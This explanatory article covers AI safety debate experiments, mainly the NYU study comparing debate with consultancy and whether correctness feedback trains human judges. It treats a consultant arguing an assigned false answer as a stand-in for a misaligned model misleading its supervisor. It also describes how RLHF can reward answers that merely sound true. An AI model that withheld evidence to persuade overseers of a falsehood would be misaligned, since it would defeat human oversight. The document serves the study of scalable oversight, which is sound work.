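# Training human judges with correctness feedback in debate experiments

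## Debate experiments and how their judges are measured

A debate experiment tests whether a person, called the judge, can find the right answer to a question by listening to two better-informed debaters argue for opposite answers. The debaters may be people or AI models. AI safety researchers run these experiments because they expect that people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do, a problem called scalable oversight. In some experiments, the researchers tell the judge after each verdict which answer was correct. This correctness feedback gives the judge a chance to improve, so these experiments train judges as well as measure them.

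### Why people might need debate

Developers already use human judgments to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and the model is trained to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training rewards answers that sound true, whether or not they are.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others, such as a robot's backflip, that a person cannot perform but can easily judge. In the hardest cases, a person cannot judge an answer even when it comes with an explanation, because its flaw is too subtle to notice.

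For the hardest cases, Irving and his co-authors propose a game in which two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In one example, the agents are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge can follow the point about passports without having thought of it. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the researchers say that only experiment can show where that holds.

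They also give a mathematical argument in which a simple algorithm H replaces the human. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. If one agent offers an answer x and H checks it, the two can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true", a class called NP. If an opponent may reply with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true", so an opening statement wins only if it survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory.

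The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge chosen by the theorist. It does not cover human judges, who misread, lose patience and change with experience. The paper's one experiment used a machine judge, an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

### One question under debate and under consultancy

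Testing human judges requires questions with known answers that the debaters can look up and the judge cannot. Most of the studies with human judges discussed here use a hidden-passage task, in which the judge answers a reading question but only the debaters can see the source text. The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built from English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Hired writers read each text in full and wrote four-option questions about it. One group of annotators then answered with no time limit, while another had 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. Questions that most of the timed group got wrong went into the HARD subset, which holds about half of the 6,737 questions. The majority vote of new readers with the full text was still correct on 89.1% of that subset, so its questions are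 hard to answer by skimming but mostly fair.

The New York University study *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used HARD questions about old science-fiction stories, with the options cut to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The paper includes transcripts for one such question under two protocols. The question asks why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A, the correct one, is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

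Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified as verbatim. The judge started at 50% for each answer.

1. Debater A quoted a passage about the arrest of two Cuban agents with a cache of arms, and their complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B, partly from a misreading: the judge thought that A's evidence had not mentioned arms.
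2. Debater A pointed out the mistake. The judge admitted it, moved to 60% for A and asked how exactly anyone had framed the Cubans.
3. Debater A quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, lifted from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car. Debater B quoted more of the sale, as the judge had asked, and so happened to show Pashkov pocketing that same invoice. The judge finished at 99% for A.

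Consultancy is the comparison protocol. The judge sees the same two answers but talks to only one expert, the consultant, who argues for whichever answer the experimenters assigned. Here the consultant was assigned B, and led with the line about a disturbance close to the United States and kept returning to it. The judge asked what the other side would argue, then for the opening and closing lines of the story, then for evidence of Pashkov's own intentions. The consultant mentioned the arrests and called the case for A a tough sell, but never quoted the line about the invoice in the stolen car. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge settled on B at 60%, remarking that the consultant might be hiding evidence. The judge was right about that but had no way of knowing what to ask for.

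Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were interesting. Across the study, judges were right in 84% of debates between humans and 74% of consultancies with humans, a smaller gap than in these transcripts but in the same direction.

### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. Michael and colleagues do this partly to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a lone expert tries to persuade someone who cannot check the expert's claims. They also want consultancy to be comparable to debate. In a debate one side always defends the truth, so a judge with no other information should start at 50% confidence in each answer, and the rule gives consultancy the same starting point. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024)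 similarly describes the 50% rule as a way to imitate a misaligned model and the hidden story as a way to create a gap in capability.

The rule also means that a judge gains nothing by trusting the consultant blindly. Such a judge would be right in every honest session and wrong in every dishonest one, which averages to 50%. If the same judge blindly trusted an expert who is right 90% of the time, the judge would score 90%.

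That arithmetic is behind a dispute over the consultancy baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the same position as a consultancy judge, which makes the comparison realistic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that forcing the expert to defend false answers weakens consultancy, and drops that requirement from its own comparison. Both points seem fair. Consultancy accuracy is a reasonable measure of how well people resist an expert who may be lying, but it is a poor estimate of how often they go wrong with an assistant that is usually honest.

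### Accuracy, calibration and two scores for confidence

**Judge accuracy** is the share of verdicts that pick the correct answer. A judge who gets 42 of 50 debates right has an accuracy of 84%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between judges may be due to chance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measure accuracy in consultancy by running each question with both an honest and a dishonest consultant and averaging the results. A judge who is right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest ones scores 75%.

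Accuracy also needs a baseline, because a judge may know or guess the answer beforehand. Debates about fiction mostly avoid this problem. In the New York University data, judges' initial confidence in an answer was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. For real-world subjects, researchers ask for the judge's view before and after the debate or consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did this with claims about COVID-19 and found that debate raised human accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a rise from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. The final accuracy is not far above 50%, so the judges' improvement is clear only by comparison with their accuracy before the debate.

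**Calibration** is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A calibrated judge who says "80%" ten times is right about eight times. A judge who says "80%" and is right only six times out of ten is overconfident.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) turns this into one number. The analyst sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence, usually 10 percentage points wide, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts:

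ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a judge gives 20 verdicts. Ten are at 65% confidence, and seven of those are right, a gap of 0.05. Ten are at 95%, and eight of those are right, a gap of 0.15. The ECE is half of 0.05 plus half of 0.15, or 0.10, where zero would be perfect. With ten verdicts in a bin, a single changed verdict shifts that bin's accuracy by 10 percentage points, so ECE is noisy in small experiments.

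Another weakness of expected calibration error (ECE) is that a judge who answers "50%" every time, and would be right half the time by guessing, gets a perfect score of zero without giving any information about which answer is correct.

The **Brier score** penalizes the judge who always answers "50%". It is the average, over all verdicts, of the squared difference between 1 and the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. In "The Cool War", the debate judge gave the correct answer 99%, for a score of 0.0001, and the consultancy judge gave it 40%, for a score of 0.36. Always answering "50%" gives a score of 0.25. The judge with 20 verdicts scores about 0.20, which is better despite the worse ECE.

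The Brier score also rewards judges for reporting their true beliefs. A judge who believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and a worse score of about 0.29 by reporting 99%. Statisticians call such a rule proper. Michael and colleagues used another proper rule, scoring judges by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer, with a small deduction for every extra round.

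### The judge's skill as a variable

All of these numbers depend on the particular judge and when the judge was tested, as well as on debate itself. Irving and Askell (2019) made this point in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, before anyone had run a large debate experiment with people. They suggest that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Judges who follow arguments and give up a bias once someone exposes it may reach answers that no unaided judge could reach. But if judges welcome flattering evidence, debaters learn to supply it, and the judges may end up further from the truth. Debate would therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this threshold an intuition and say they do not know whether people are above it.

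Irving and Askell ask whether training can make judges good enough for debate to work, but they don't answer the question. They hope for "superjudges" because of results in forecasting, where brief training in probability improved people's predictions of world events for a year or two, and the best amateurs, the "superforecasters", continued to outperform others for years. Forecasting is only an analogy, though, since nobody in a forecasting tournament is trying to mislead the forecaster.

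They also ask whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. They note that expertise often does not, though the ability to weigh arguments might. This matters because judges can get correctness feedback only on questions whose answers somebody already knows, while supervisors would most want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the New York University study, describes in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* the plan to train judges extensively on questions with checkable answers and then have them judge harder and stranger ones. He calls that transfer a big open question and worries about blind spots that no amount of correction would remove.

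Judges differ in accuracy. The two best judges in the New York University study made no mistakes in a combined 36 human debates, though selecting them after seeing the results overstates their skill. Differences between judges could come from talent, practice or feedback, and an accuracy figure alone cannot distinguish these causes.

Any experiment that gives judges correctness feedback raises three questions. Does the feedback change how often judges are right and how well their confidence matches their accuracy? If they improve, is it because they have learned to spot dishonest arguments, become more suspicious of all debaters, or got used to the habits of a few? Can judges keep learning fast enough as debaters get better at persuading them?

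## What judges are told after a debate, step by step

When a judge in the New York University study ended a debate, the software showed everyone in it which answer was correct. Michael and colleagues added a score, a questionnaire, a ranking of participants and group discussions of debates that had gone wrong. Judges could learn something different from each of these.

### Participants who both debated and judged

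The researchers recruited 19 people, all employed by the university during the study. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive debating experience. Six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years.

All of the judges had also signed up to debate, so someone might defend a false answer in one session and judge another person's defense of one in the next. Debating therefore also teaches people how to judge, since someone who has had to steer a judge away from a damaging quotation knows something about how others do it. This makes it harder to tell how much of any improvement in judging came from feedback on verdicts.

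For each story, usually two or three participants read the text and debated questions about it. The rest each judged only one question about that story, because a first debate would have revealed parts of the text. The study ran from February to August 2023. The researchers introduced consultancy in June and GPT-4 as an AI debater in July, so participants had more experience by the time they encountered these.

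In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman recalls that students came in for several hours a week over several months. Judges earned an hourly wage that did not depend on their scores. Bowman describes the other incentives as "cookies and praise".

### From the opening credence to the verdict

The judge went first, reading the question and the two answers and giving each answer a probability, called a credence. Both debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The researchers chose this order after pilot sessions to keep the first speaker from framing the whole debate and to have the dishonest debater commit to a story before seeing the honest debater's.

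From then on the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. On their turn, the judge could ask questions, explain how the evidence looked so far or tell a debater what still needed proof. The judge also updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see. In pilot debates where the judge stayed silent, debaters kept repeating points because they could not tell which ones they had won, judges' basic confusions went unaddressed, and honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated the strength of their case.

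The software held back each debater's speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have given them away. It also hid participants' names during the debate. Such precautions matter more when judges get correctness feedback. A judge who sees the right answer after every debate could soon notice that the slower writer is usually lying, and would then become more accurate without getting any better at weighing arguments.

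At the end of each turn, the judge chose whether to pay for another round or stop. If the judge stopped, the current probabilities became the final verdict.

### What a verdict earns

The judge's score for a session is

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible score is 0, for complete confidence in the right answer with no continuations. These are the scores before the deduction for length:

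| Confidence in the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 |

A judge who chooses an answer at 90% confidence scores log₂(0.9), or −0.15, if the answer is right. If it is wrong, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.1 and scores log₂(0.1), or −3.32. Two continuations would lower these scores to −0.25 and −3.42. Compared with answering 50%, the judge scores 0.85 points more when right and 2.32 points less when wrong.

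In the debate about "The Cool War", the judge asked for two more rounds, then put 99% on the correct answer, for a score of about −0.11. The consultancy judge put 40% on the correct answer after eleven turns from the consultant. Counting ten continuations, that judge's score was about −1.82, and the penalty for length made up more than a quarter of the loss.

Before judges committed to their probabilities, a bar graph on the screen showed the score the current ones would earn if A were correct and if B were correct.

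Like the Brier score, this rule is proper, and Michael and colleagues include a proof. Suppose that a judge believes answer A has probability q of being correct, but reports p. The expected score, before the deduction, is

q log₂(p) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

An honest report would earn the same expression with q in place of p inside the logarithms. The honest report is better by

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

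This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The deduction for length is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. A judge who wants the best average score should therefore report exactly what he or she believes.

The deduction discourages long debates, which would defeat the purpose of the experiment. Debaters quote the story in every round, so with enough rounds the judge could read most of it and would no longer depend on them. The researchers chose 0.05 by considering how much another round could improve a judge's expected score. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% confident can expect a score of −0.47, and one who is 92% confident can expect −0.40, so moving from 90% to 92% gains 0.07, which is more than the deduction. But a judge who is still at 50% would need to expect to reach about 64% for another round to be worthwhile. Judges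 often stopped too early anyway, and the researchers suggest this may be because another round also took time and effort.

On average, judges scored −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. A judge who immediately answered 50% would have scored −1.

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Debaters lost no points for longer debates, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise have argued badly to end the debate sooner.

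The researchers ranked participants by average score on three leaderboards, for judges, debaters with the correct answer and debaters with the incorrect one, and asked everyone to aim for the best average. The judges' leaderboard slightly weakens the incentive to report confidence honestly. A judge who cares only about coming first might gamble on extreme confidence, although a single wrong judgment at 99% confidence is hard to make up for.

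### The reveal, the form and the group sessions

Judges learned the correct answer as soon as they stopped judging. It was the answer that the reading question's writer had marked as correct, and the researchers told judges to look for that answer. When in doubt, judges could ask themselves what the question's writer probably had in mind.

Everyone then filled in a feedback form. Judges explained in their own words why they had got the answer right or wrong. They rated how sound their reasoning had been, given what they knew at the time, on a scale from 1 (critical mistakes) to 5. They also rated how compelling each debater's evidence was, how clearly each debater argued and how well each answered the other side. Other questions covered the demands judges had made on the debaters and who they thought the debaters were. Participants could see one another's names only after submitting the form.

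The researchers used the forms to analyze the results, but filling one in could also teach the judge something. A judge who has just lost 3.32 points has to write down a reason for the mistake while the debate is still fresh. But the reason is the judge's own guess, and the judge still has not read the story. Debaters answered different questions, including how accurately each side had represented the facts and how well each had used the available evidence, which a mistaken judge would most want to know.

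Judges could learn why a verdict had failed in the group sessions, where participants regularly reviewed debates that had gone wrong and discussed what judges and debaters could have done better. They discussed a story only after everyone had debated or judged it, so that nobody gave away its plot to a future judge. A judge who learned the correct answer at once might therefore wait much longer to hear why the verdict was wrong.

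Regular sessions also started late, when participants were already experienced with human debates and were getting used to consultancy and AI debaters. These took up most of the discussion, and the tactics participants recorded are mostly ways to question a consultant or catch out GPT-4. The sessions therefore probably helped less with judging human debates than with the other conditions, although participants could also talk informally once a story was finished.

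### Why judges got feedback immediately

Michael and colleagues explain in a footnote that they wanted judges to change their strategy after mistakes and become as effective as possible. They aimed to get as close as they could, with limited data, to the Nash equilibrium of debate between humans, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

The theoretical case for debate is about skilled play. If judges are easy to fool at first but learn quickly, an experiment with beginners would underestimate debate. With unlimited data, researchers could let everyone play thousands of rounds and ignore the early ones. Michael and colleagues had only 413 sessions in total, so they needed people to improve faster, and telling them the correct answers after a debate was one way to do that.

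The original debate proposal has judges rule against any debater they catch in a lie. In this experiment, honest debaters sometimes misread the story, so the researchers let judges decide what to conclude from a false statement. This increased the need for feedback, because judges need some idea of how often honest debaters make mistakes, and the revealed answers are evidence about that.

Feedback does not guarantee that play reaches an equilibrium. Debaters also learned from each result, but the researchers acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or abandoned them too soon. A judge who has adapted to these 18 colleagues may still be unprepared for a more skilled dishonest debater.

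Judges in the New York University study reached 84% accuracy in human debates while getting feedback as they went, so that figure comes closer to showing what people can do with practice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each participant judges a single debate. Nothing carries over between debates, so the results show what people can do without practice.

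The footnote ends with the caveat that correctness feedback "will not necessarily be available" when AI debaters train against AI judges or when people use a debate system in practice. Michael and colleagues still think feedback could be useful earlier in the process. They suggest giving skilled human judges calibration training and continuous feedback on questions with known answers, training an AI judge on their verdicts, and having humans keep checking that AI judge on new subjects.

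### An outcome, a score and an explanation

The procedure gives judges three main signals, which are easiest to tell apart in a failed session. In the consultancy session on "The Cool War", for example, the judge ended by giving the wrong answer a 60% probability.

The **outcome** is that answer A was correct. From this, judges can work out that the consultant was arguing for a false answer, but not how they could have noticed. The outcome doesn't show whether they should have asked more about the arrested Cubans, been warier of a consultant who kept repeating one quotation, or simply trusted consultants less.

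The **score** also reflects the judge's confidence. At 60% confidence, the judge lost 1.32 points for the mistake, before the deduction for length. At 99%, the judge would have lost 6.64. A single score depends heavily on luck, since a judge who is rightly 90% confident will still be wrong one time in ten. A poor average over many sessions can show a judge that they need to be more cautious or stop sooner, but it doesn't help them tell which debater is lying.

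An **explanation** could be that the consultant never quoted the story's line about an invoice in a stolen car. The judge can then think about which question would have brought the line out. Explanations can also be wrong. People who know the answer can easily find a reason they should have seen it coming, and that reason may not help in the next debate.

### What psychologists found about feedback

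Psychologists have compared outcomes with explanations as feedback for decades, mostly in experiments on *multiple-cue probability learning*. Over many trials, the participant predicts a number or category from several cues that are only partly reliable. Outcome feedback is the correct answer, given after a trial. Cognitive feedback describes how the cues relate to the answer, how the participant has been using them, or both.

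A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divides cognitive feedback into three components. *Task information* describes how the cues relate to the correct answer, *cognitive information* describes how the participant used the cues, and *functional validity information* describes how the participant's judgments relate to the task. The review suggests that task information caused the improvements.

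In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992), Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues tested this with 133 students who predicted how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four combinations of feedback, or none, and repeated the task. Every group that received task information did better than the group without feedback. Cognitive information alone did not help, and adding the other components to task information did not improve performance further. In *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (1994), Balzer, Hammer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 323 students and again found that task information was necessary. It made little difference whether the information was shown as graphs or numbers, or in more detail.

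Those two experiments did not include a group that received only outcomes. Some earlier experiments did, and *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarizes them. Todd and Hammond (1965) had 72 students estimate a number from three features of a drawing. Students who could compare their own use of the features with how much each one really mattered improved more than those who saw only the correct number. Seeing the correct number as well gave them no extra benefit. Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) reported that, in an experiment with 30 students, showing outcomes after every trial made performance worse.

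Telling people the correct answer can do harm when cues are only partly reliable. A sensible judgment will sometimes turn out wrong, and a person who changes method after every miss will drop good methods along with bad ones. Goldsberry, in *The Effects of Feedback and Predictability of Human Judgment*, proposed that cognitive feedback has an advantage partly because the task is unpredictable. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Adelman, in *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, found that cognitive feedback led to higher achievement even on a perfectly predictable task, as long as the task's content gave no hint about how it worked.

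People can still learn from outcomes if they see enough of them. In one experiment that Holzworth summarizes, 29 nurses made 200 predictions from three cues and saw the outcome each time. They weighted the cues in the right order within the first 20 trials. When the experimenters reversed the order halfway through, the nurses did not weight the cues correctly again until the third block of 20 trials after the change. In a similar experiment with 57 people, the correlation between predictions and correct values reached about 0.73, and the highest possible was 0.83.

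Debate judges get far fewer trials. If all 19 participants in the New York University study judged equally often, each gave about 22 verdicts across all conditions and only about eight in debates between humans. The nurses also knew which three cues to look at, whereas a debate judge has to discover whether quotation length, tone, evasiveness or something else is worth attention. In a 1973 experiment by Castellan with 595 students, irrelevant cues still impaired performance after as many as 400 trials.

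The official answers were also sometimes doubtful. After reading the whole story, debaters rated them as no better than arguable in about 13% of cases. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) found that people made worse judgments as their feedback became less accurate, mainly because they applied what they knew less consistently. On a badly written question, a judge could reason soundly and still be penalized when the answer was revealed.

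However, outcome feedback may teach more in debate than in laboratory tasks where people see only three numbers on a card. A debate judge who learns the correct answer can go back over the arguments and look for the step that misled them.

Explanations have a mixed record too. Weston, Newell and colleagues note in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) that when a task uses categories instead of quantities, adding to plain outcome feedback often doesn't help, or does harm. Their three experiments show that extra feedback can work in such tasks, which include choosing between two answers, if it helps people infer a cue's polarity, meaning which answer the cue points to. Debate judges need the same help. For instance, it isn't obvious whether a debater's eagerness to answer questions is a sign of honesty, and participants in the group sessions advised one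 another not to treat it as one.

Knowing that a belief is mistaken may not be enough to change it. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, a study of how people judge their own learning, describes errors in these judgments as very difficult to correct, with only small improvements when correction works at all. Overconfidence in a verdict is a similar error in judging oneself, so judges may need more than an explanation to correct it.

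Judges seem to learn least from the leaderboard. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a review and meta-analysis, suggests that feedback becomes less effective as it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves. A rank mostly shows judges how they compare with their colleagues. It may make them try harder, but it doesn't show them which arguments they misread.

On this evidence, the group discussions should have taught judges the most about recognizing false arguments, provided participants identified signs that distinguish false arguments from true ones. The score is better suited to teaching judges how confident to be. Both conclusions are inferences from simpler tasks, because every judge in the New York University study could receive all of these signals and the researchers did not compare judges who received different ones. The discussions also did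 not fully provide what Balzer and his co-authors call task information, because participants reviewed mainly the failures. To learn whether a sign is reliable, judges would also need to know how often it appears when the debater is telling the truth.

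## Whether accuracy rose with feedback in the New York University study

The published results of the New York University study do not show whether judges became more accurate as they got feedback. Michael and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for each condition, averaged over all judges and months, and do not plot accuracy against experience. Every judge also got feedback, so there is no comparison group without it.

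### Accuracy in the four conditions

The judges were people in all 413 sessions. "Human" and "AI" in this table describe the debaters and consultants.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | February 2023 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | June 2023 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | July 2023 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | July 2023 |

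The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The published figures fit 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. If one more of those debates had ended in a wrong verdict, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 21 percentage points.

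Later evidence makes the advantage of debate more believable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy after debate and 60.0% after consultancy (p < 0.01).

The results for GPT-4, the AI debater, are mainly of historical interest. Accuracy in the two AI conditions did not differ significantly from accuracy in either human condition. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted an average of 127 new characters per round of debate, out of a possible 500 for the two sides, while human debaters quoted 362. About 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges rated how well debaters answered each other from 1 to 5, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and humans 2.5.

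These figures come from one model with one set of prompts in the summer of 2023. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the study and its successors, Michael (2024) says that Khan and his co-authors had since prompted frontier models to debate and persuade much more effectively.

### Why the averages do not show learning

Accuracy was lower in all three conditions that started late than in those that started early. This might suggest that months of judging human debates had not made participants better at judging everything, since they should have brought that skill to the later conditions.

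That doesn't show that judges failed to learn, because the later conditions may have been harder. Judges told the researchers that human consultancies felt considerably harder than human debates because they couldn't tell whether a consultant was lying or hiding something. The averages fit two explanations. Practice may have helped judges with consultancy, in which case accuracy would have been even lower without it and the 10-point gap understates the advantage of debate. Or practice with debates may have been little use when only one expert was talking, so the gap may partly reflect judges' inexperience with consultancy.

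A rise in accuracy within human debates alone would be easier to interpret, but the debaters were also learning from the results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* shows that accuracy can rise when only the debaters improve. The researchers trained AI models to win debates in front of an AI judge, which became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, even though it was never trained on their transcripts. In the New York University study, human judges could likewise have become more accurate because honest debaters learned to pick better quotations. Dishonest debaters who learned to mislead could also have lowered accuracy and hidden real progress by the judges.

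The mix of participants also changed, because the researchers hired different people over the spring and summer and some worked much faster than others. Such a change can look like learning even if no judge improves. For example, say one judge is right 75% of the time throughout the study and another is right 95% of the time. If the weaker judge gives three quarters of the early verdicts and the stronger judge gives three quarters of the late ones, average accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

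### What the statistical check controls for

Michael and colleagues knew that different people had judged in different conditions, and used a mixed-effects model to check whether this explained their main result. The model estimates the probability that judge j is right in condition s:

P(correct) = σ(b₀ + bₛ + uⱼ + uₛⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. b₀ sets the accuracy of a typical judge in human debate, and bₛ is the shift for another condition. uⱼ is the judge's general skill, and uₛⱼ is any additional strength or weakness the judge has in that condition. The model treats the two judge terms as random draws from bell curves and estimates their widths.

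The estimate for b₀ is 1.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 86% for a typical judge in human debate. Human consultancy lowers this by 0.7, which gives about 75%. The difference is still barely significant (p = 0.0487), so the changing mix of judges probably does not account for the gap.

However, the model has no term for the date or for how many sessions a judge had completed, so it treats each judge's skill as fixed. A judge who began at 75% and finished at 93% would look much the same as one who stayed at 84% throughout. The model therefore cannot detect learning or remove its effects from a comparison between conditions that started months apart.

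The analysis has no term for the debaters either, so it can't separate a good judge from one who happened to hear skilled honest debaters. The researchers checked stories and questions separately. If the choice of story largely decided whether judges were right, verdicts on the same story should vary less than verdicts in general. In human debates they varied slightly more. This is reassuring, but the check is rough because there were fewer than three human debates per story on average. It also counts 155 human debates, while the main results count 154. The discrepancy matters mainly because the main result depends on so few verdicts.

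### Later work on the same data

Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the study's data through the university's archive. An analyst could plot a learning curve for each judge by sorting their verdicts by date, but no such published analysis is known.

The closest evidence comes from a test by Dan Valentine, a co-author of Khan's debate study, and his colleagues. They gave the transcripts of the human sessions to a GPT-4 judge, which was more accurate on debates than on consultancies and agreed with the human judges much more often on debates. Valentine gives no figures, and the results did not go into his team's paper, but they suggest that the advantage of debate does not depend entirely on the practice that human judges had.

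The same method could help to show whether the human judges learned. If an AI judge with fixed abilities read the debates in the order they took place, any rise in its accuracy would have to come from changes in the debates. A larger rise among the human judges would suggest that they had learned something. The comparison would still miss part of their learning, because the transcripts include the judges' questions, and a judge who learns to ask better questions makes the debate more informative for the AI judge too.

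In his 2024 talk, Michael reports the advantage of debate and the better calibration of its judges, but he does not report any change in judges over time. He says that making debate work will probably take "a lot of humans in the loop, a lot of feedback", but he is referring to the human input needed to train AI models to debate and judge, on the scale that companies already invest in RLHF, and not to telling judges the correct answers.

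### How many debates a learning curve would need

Even a careful analysis of the released data might not settle the matter, because 154 human debates are too few. Suppose that judges were right in 80% of the first 77 debates and 88% of the last 77. This would be a large improvement, since it would cut their mistakes by 40%. It would also fit the overall average of 84%. A standard test divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance:

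z = (0.88 − 0.80) ÷ √(0.84 × 0.16 × (1/77 + 1/77)) = 0.08 ÷ 0.059 ≈ 1.4

Correct verdicts rose from about 62 to about 68. The difference has a z of 1.4, below the 1.96 usually required for significance. It could easily be luck, since a difference this large would appear about 18% of the time if judges had not changed at all.

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If judges had truly improved from 80% to 88%, two groups of 77 debates would reveal it only about 27% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which would require this many debates in each half:

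n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 325

An experiment comparing judges who got feedback with judges who did not would need about 650 debates in total to detect a difference in accuracy between 80% and 88%. That is more than four times as many as the study had, and the team took nearly a year to get from its first pilot sessions to its final results.

With 77 debates in each half, researchers could reliably detect only a much larger improvement, from about 76% to about 92%. Michael and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 92.5%, because some of the official answers were doubtful. They note that the true limit could be higher, since people can sometimes guess which answer a question's writer intended. If this estimate is about right, researchers could have reliably detected learning only if judges had improved almost to the limit.

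These calculations treat every debate as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are, because the same people judged repeatedly and several debates shared a story. If accuracy rose steadily throughout the study, fitting a trend to all 154 debates would raise z only from about 1.4 to about 1.6. Judges' scores might show progress sooner than their accuracy, because the scores also reflect confidence, but a few very confident mistakes can dominate an average score. Following individual judges avoids the problem of a changing pool, but with only about eight human debates per judge, changing a single verdict would shift a comparison of the first four with the last four by 25 percentage points.

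Small samples are a problem in other debate research too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the accuracy of human judges who deliberated together rose from 52% to 63%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Differences between judges

The two judges who made no mistakes in their combined 36 human debates were both authors of the study, and one of them was Julian Michael. The authors were the participants in the first pilot sessions in 2022, so they had practiced before the main study began. They had also designed the protocol and knew exactly how the questions had been chosen, and they may have been more motivated than the hired students. Practice could explain the two judges' record, but their knowledge of the study's design or greater motivation could explain it equally well.

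Without these two, the other judges were right in about 94 of 118 human debates, or 80%. The 74% for consultancy still includes any sessions that the two authors judged, so the six-point difference between the figures is not a reliable measure of debate's advantage.

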